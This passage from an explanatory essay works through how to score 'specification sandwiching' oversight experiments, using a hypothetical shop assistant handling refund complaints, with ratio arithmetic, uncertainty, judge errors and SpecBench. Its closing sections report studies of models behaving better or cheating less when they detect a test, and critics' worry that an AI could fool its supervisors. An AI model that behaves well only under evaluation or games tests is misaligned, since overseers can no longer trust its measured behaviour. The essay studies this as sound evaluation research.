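and on the changed cases alone it is

(55 − 10) / (88 − 10) = 45 / 78 ≈ 58%

The figure for changed cases better measures how far the method moves the assistant towards the owner's later view. The overall figure is closer to what she would notice in her shop, provided the test complaints resemble the ones she receives. Researchers should also report the approval rates, because the ratio doesn't show the size of the gap. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment recovered a similar share of its gap but gained only 2.1 points, compared with 10.5 here.

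On the unchanged cases the same formula gives

(267 − 270) / (276 − 270) = −3 / 6 = −50%

This result comes from only three replies out of 300, so it is less alarming than it looks. If the owner had approved 271 of the ceiling's replies instead of 276, the score would be −300%. If she had approved 268, it would be +150%, even though the method would then be the worst of the three assistants. At 270, the formula divides by zero. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the floor beats the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mainly reports plain accuracy because the ratio varied between weak supervisors without giving useful insight.

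For unchanged cases, reporting only the difference of three replies is better. Researchers should still look at that difference, since an oversight method can spoil replies that were fine before. For example, a critic that objects to every refund might teach the assistant to distrust ordinary customers.

The 58% can also hide which of the owner's problems the method solved. Suppose her first-day ratings show that 60 of the changed cases involve things she already wanted but hadn't written down, such as not inventing delivery dates, and the other 40 involve policies she changed her mind about.

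| Assistant | Approved, things she forgot to say (60) | Approved, things she changed her mind about (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 7 | 3 |
| Method | 48 | 7 |
| Ceiling | 54 | 34 |
| Gap recovered | 87% | 13% |

This method closes most of the specification gap but hardly any of the idealization gap. Another method could reach the same 58% by closing the two gaps more evenly.

### How uncertain the result is

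A standard approximation for ratios, which treats the three assistants' results as independent, gives a 95% range of about 30% to 70% for the overall score and about 44% to 71% for the changed cases. For the 40 cases where the owner changed her mind, the range is about −5% to 31%, so the method may have had no effect on those cases. On the unchanged cases, the difference between floor and ceiling is 6 replies, give or take 14. Because that difference could easily be zero, the ratio has no useful range.

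A better calculation takes into account that all three assistants answered the same complaints. Researchers draw 400 complaints at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping the three replies to each complaint together, and compute the gap recovered. They repeat the draw and the computation a few thousand times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This range will usually be narrower, because a complaint that is hard for one assistant tends to be hard for the others.

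Neither calculation covers chance differences between training runs. If a second run of the same method reached 77% instead of 80.5%, the gap recovered would fall from 50% to 33%. Researchers who train each assistant several times can resample the training runs along with the complaints.

Averaging the ratios of several owners is a mistake. Suppose one owner has the results above, and another barely changes her mind, so that her floor and ceiling differ by only 1 point. If the method scores 2 points below her floor, her gap recovered is −200%, and the two owners' average is −75%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives (10.5 − 2) / (21 + 1), or about 39%, which describes both owners more fairly. To generalise to other owners, researchers also need to resample whole owners, and two are far too few for that.

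### When the judge makes mistakes

Some of an AI judge's mistakes do little harm to the ratio. Let p be the share of an assistant's replies that the owner would really approve. If the judge wrongly passes a share a of the bad replies and wrongly rejects a share b of the good ones, the measured approval rate is

p′ = a + (1 − a − b)p

Every difference between two assistants' rates then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a − b, which cancels in the ratio. If the judge gets 10% of both good and bad replies wrong, the three rates become 66%, 74.4% and 82.8%. The gap recovered is 8.4 / 16.8, which is still 50%. But the gap is smaller and the verdicts are noisier, so the 95% range widens from 30–70% to about 21–79%.

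The cancellation requires a and b each to be the same for all three assistants, but they can differ from each other, so the judge need not be equally harsh and lenient. If the judge is too lenient toward the ceiling alone and raises the ceiling's rate by 3 points, the gap recovered falls to 44%. If the same error affects only the method's rate, the gap recovered rises to 64%.

The error rates also have to be the same for changed and unchanged cases, which is less likely. An AI judge may apply conventional ideas of good customer service where the owner's refined rules are unusual. Suppose it gets 30% of verdicts wrong on changed cases and 5% on unchanged ones, whichever assistant wrote the reply. The overall gap recovered then drops to about 42%, while the gap recovered on changed cases stays at 58% on average. This is another reason for researchers to report the changed cases separately.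 They should also have the owner judge more of those cases herself.

### When the method's own adviser shaped the standard

Even a perfect judge of the owner's views can't correct for an adviser who steered those views. Suppose the guide that helped her reflect runs on the same model as the critic in the method arm, and the method scores 80.5% by her refined standard. Similar owners start from the same instruction but reflect with an experienced shopkeeper, and by their standard the method scores 75%.

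Researchers have to work out all three rates again for the other owners, because the old floor and ceiling rates came from the first owner's standard and the other owners may simply be stricter with everybody. Putting 75% into the old calculation gives (75 − 70) / 21, or 24%, but the difference could come from a stricter standard rather than from steering.

| Standard | Floor | Method | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
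|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped by the method's own adviser | 70% | 80.5% | 91% | 50% |
| Independent, if those owners are stricter with every assistant | 64.5% | 75% | 85.5% | 50% |
| Independent, if the adviser favoured the method | 70% | 75% | 90% | 25% |

The lower score in the middle row is not evidence against the method. In the last row, half of the apparent success depended on who advised the owner.

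Researchers only need to judge the floor again by the independent standard, because it was trained on the first specification, which has not changed. They need to train a new ceiling, because the old one learned the rules that the first guide helped to write. If they only judged the old ceiling again, it might score 80%. The gap recovered would then be (75 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 50% again, and the ceiling's low score would hide the problem. Researchers also need to identify again which complaints are changed cases, since the two refined specifications may differ from the first in different places.

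### Testing models on updated rules

Developers and users revise their rules, so it matters whether a test result survives a revision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, introduced SpecBench, a test of how well models follow rules written for a particular use. It has 1,500 prompts in five settings, among them children's stories, health education and travel planning, and 103 rules, about half of them concerned with safety. An AI judge marks each rule as met, broken or irrelevant. A reply that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other reply scores

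0.3 + 0.7 × (share of the relevant non-safety rules that it meets)

The best of the 33 models they tested, GPT-5-chat, scored 82%. GPT-4.1 came second with 69%, and most scored below 65%.

A score like this could replace the plain approval rate in the shop. The owner may find an invented delivery date unacceptable however friendly the reply is, so she could give any dishonest reply a score of 0. An honest reply that met three of her five rules on tone and detail would score 0.72. The formula for the gap recovered stays the same, but the owner has to decide which rules set the score to 0 when broken.

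SpecBench also shows that a model can be given the rules and still not make full use of them. One small model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 51% to 63% when it checked its reasoning against the rules in stages before answering. The ceiling assistant in the shop may have similar room to improve, which would make the method look better than it is. If careful checking raised the ceiling from 91% to 96%, the method's score would fall from 50% to 40%.

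Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that the ranking of models stayed similar when the specifications were updated. This is some evidence that a model that follows one version of the rules well will also follow the next version well. But SpecBench includes the rules used for judging in the prompt, so the models have access to them, unlike the floor and method assistants in the shop.

Models can also keep the same ranking when their scores fall sharply. For example, three models might score 90%, 80% and 70% by the old rules and 60%, 50% and 40% by the new ones. To test the effect of training on an old specification, researchers have to train one model on each version and judge both by the new one, as they do to get the floor and ceiling.

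### From refunds to more capable AI

A good result in the shop would be useful to shopkeepers, but it might not hold for AI systems that nobody can check properly. Critics of Cotra's original proposal had the same doubt about ordinary sandwiching. Their objections also apply to specification sandwiching, though not equally strongly.

One critic thought the most likely failure was an AI whose work looks good to its supervisors but isn't, and distrusted any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback. Cotra agreed that the experts and their data should stay out of training completely, and said she should have stressed this more. Clinicians who took no part in training can then find mistakes that fooled everyone else.

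That reply helps less when the expert is the same person a month later, because an assistant that misleads her both times will score well. More capable systems will do more things that she can't see at either time, so the score could become less trustworthy just as people come to rely on it.

The same critic compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants, which even the owner knows only roughly. Although people have had this problem for centuries, the critic expected that an owner who knew the law would get a much better contract. The comparison fits specification sandwiching even better than medical advice, because the missing knowledge is partly about the owner's own wishes.

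For comparison, researchers could also give an experienced human shop assistant the same one-line instruction and have the owner judge the replies without knowing who wrote them. If the human recovered 55% of the gap, the method's 50% would look respectable, and it might be that nobody could infer the rest on the first day. If the human recovered 90%, the method would be missing things that people pick up easily.

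Another objection was that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, so success there is little evidence of success on questions where people dispute the standard itself. Specification sandwiching partly answers this because it lets the standard change, but it only covers one person's change of mind. A score from the shop does not show what an AI should do when its principals still disagree after all of them have reflected.

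Someone in the same discussion was more hopeful, and suggested that the values that determine whether AI goes disastrously wrong are mostly too obvious for anyone to think of mentioning. For example, nobody tells a cleaning robot not to flood the room. If that is right, the specification gap matters most for avoiding disaster, and the hypothetical method that recovers 87% of it and 13% of the idealization gap is better than it looks. The idealization gap would still affect whether people get what they want.

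Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their own experiments may be easier than the real problem, and both apply to the shop. One is that today's models were trained on text full of human-level work. An assistant has probably been trained on hundreds of refund policies and complaints from shopkeepers who regretted being too generous, so it can predict what this owner will eventually decide. There may be no such record for decisions that only a far more capable AI could make.

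Future models may also be better at imitating their supervisors, including their mistakes. A more capable assistant could predict very accurately what the owner would approve on the first day, and so learn the policy she later regrets. It could also be better at working out what she really wants. Nobody can tell from one model which effect will be stronger. Burns and colleagues used models whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and researchers could similarly repeat the shop experiment with a series of models. If the share of the gap recovered fell as the models improved, that would be a warning even if the latest score was still high.

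Results can also fail to carry over simply because the test data differ from the training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor under 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, so the gap recovered was negative. A method that works on complaints about kettles should therefore also be tested on complaints of a kind it was not trained on, such as those about late Christmas orders.

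### Assistants that notice the test

The remaining objection to Cotra's proposal was that an AI might behave well only while someone is testing it. Even one of the most pessimistic critics saw some value in testing whether an AI can fool people who are easy to fool, with people who are hard to fool as a check. But this works only if the AI can't yet fool the second group, researchers don't try too many times, and the AI doesn't expect anyone to check. One response to the objection was that supervisors who can see an AI's reasoning can reward it for reaching the right answer for the right reason. That may help, but the gap recovered is calculated only from the AI's replies, not its reasoning.

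The condition that the AI doesn't expect a check is now hard to meet. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

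Experimental evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, where the models had to respond to things like warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

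peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when it knows about the test. The experiment used a task that gives a model an easy chance to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may be why it had an effect when a bare announcement of a test did not in OpenAI's study.

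For the shop, the assistant's guess about what a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it notices that it is being tested. An assistant that sees forty quarrels over refunds in a row might conclude that researchers want to know whether it gives money away too easily, and become strict. If this moved all three assistants' approval rates by the same number of points, the gap recovered would stay the same. But the rates may move by different amounts, because an assistant trained with a critic has had every reply attacked and may be readier than the others to treat an odd complaint as a test.

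Researchers can measure how the assistant's beliefs about the test affect the score by running the same complaints again with one sentence added to the prompt. The sentence would announce a test, give its real purpose, or give a false one. If giving the real purpose raised the method's approvals on changed cases from 55 to 75, the original 55 would depend as much on what the assistant thought the test was for as on the oversight method.

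OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can claim progress in alignment without measuring it. It describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It treats external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and models' awareness of tests as issues for the fixed tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026), the evaluation group Transluce describes a six-week outside review, agreed to by OpenAI, of how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

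The shop's 400 complaints are a fixed test, so the score also needs to be measured in real use. All three assistants could draft replies to new complaints as they arrive, while a person decides what to send. The assistants would then have fewer clues that they were being tested, and no customer would receive a bad reply. The owner would later judge a random sample of the drafts in the usual way. If the floor stayed at 70% and the ceiling at 91% but the method dropped from 80.5% to 74%, the method would recover 19% of the gap in real use, compared with 50% on the fixed test.
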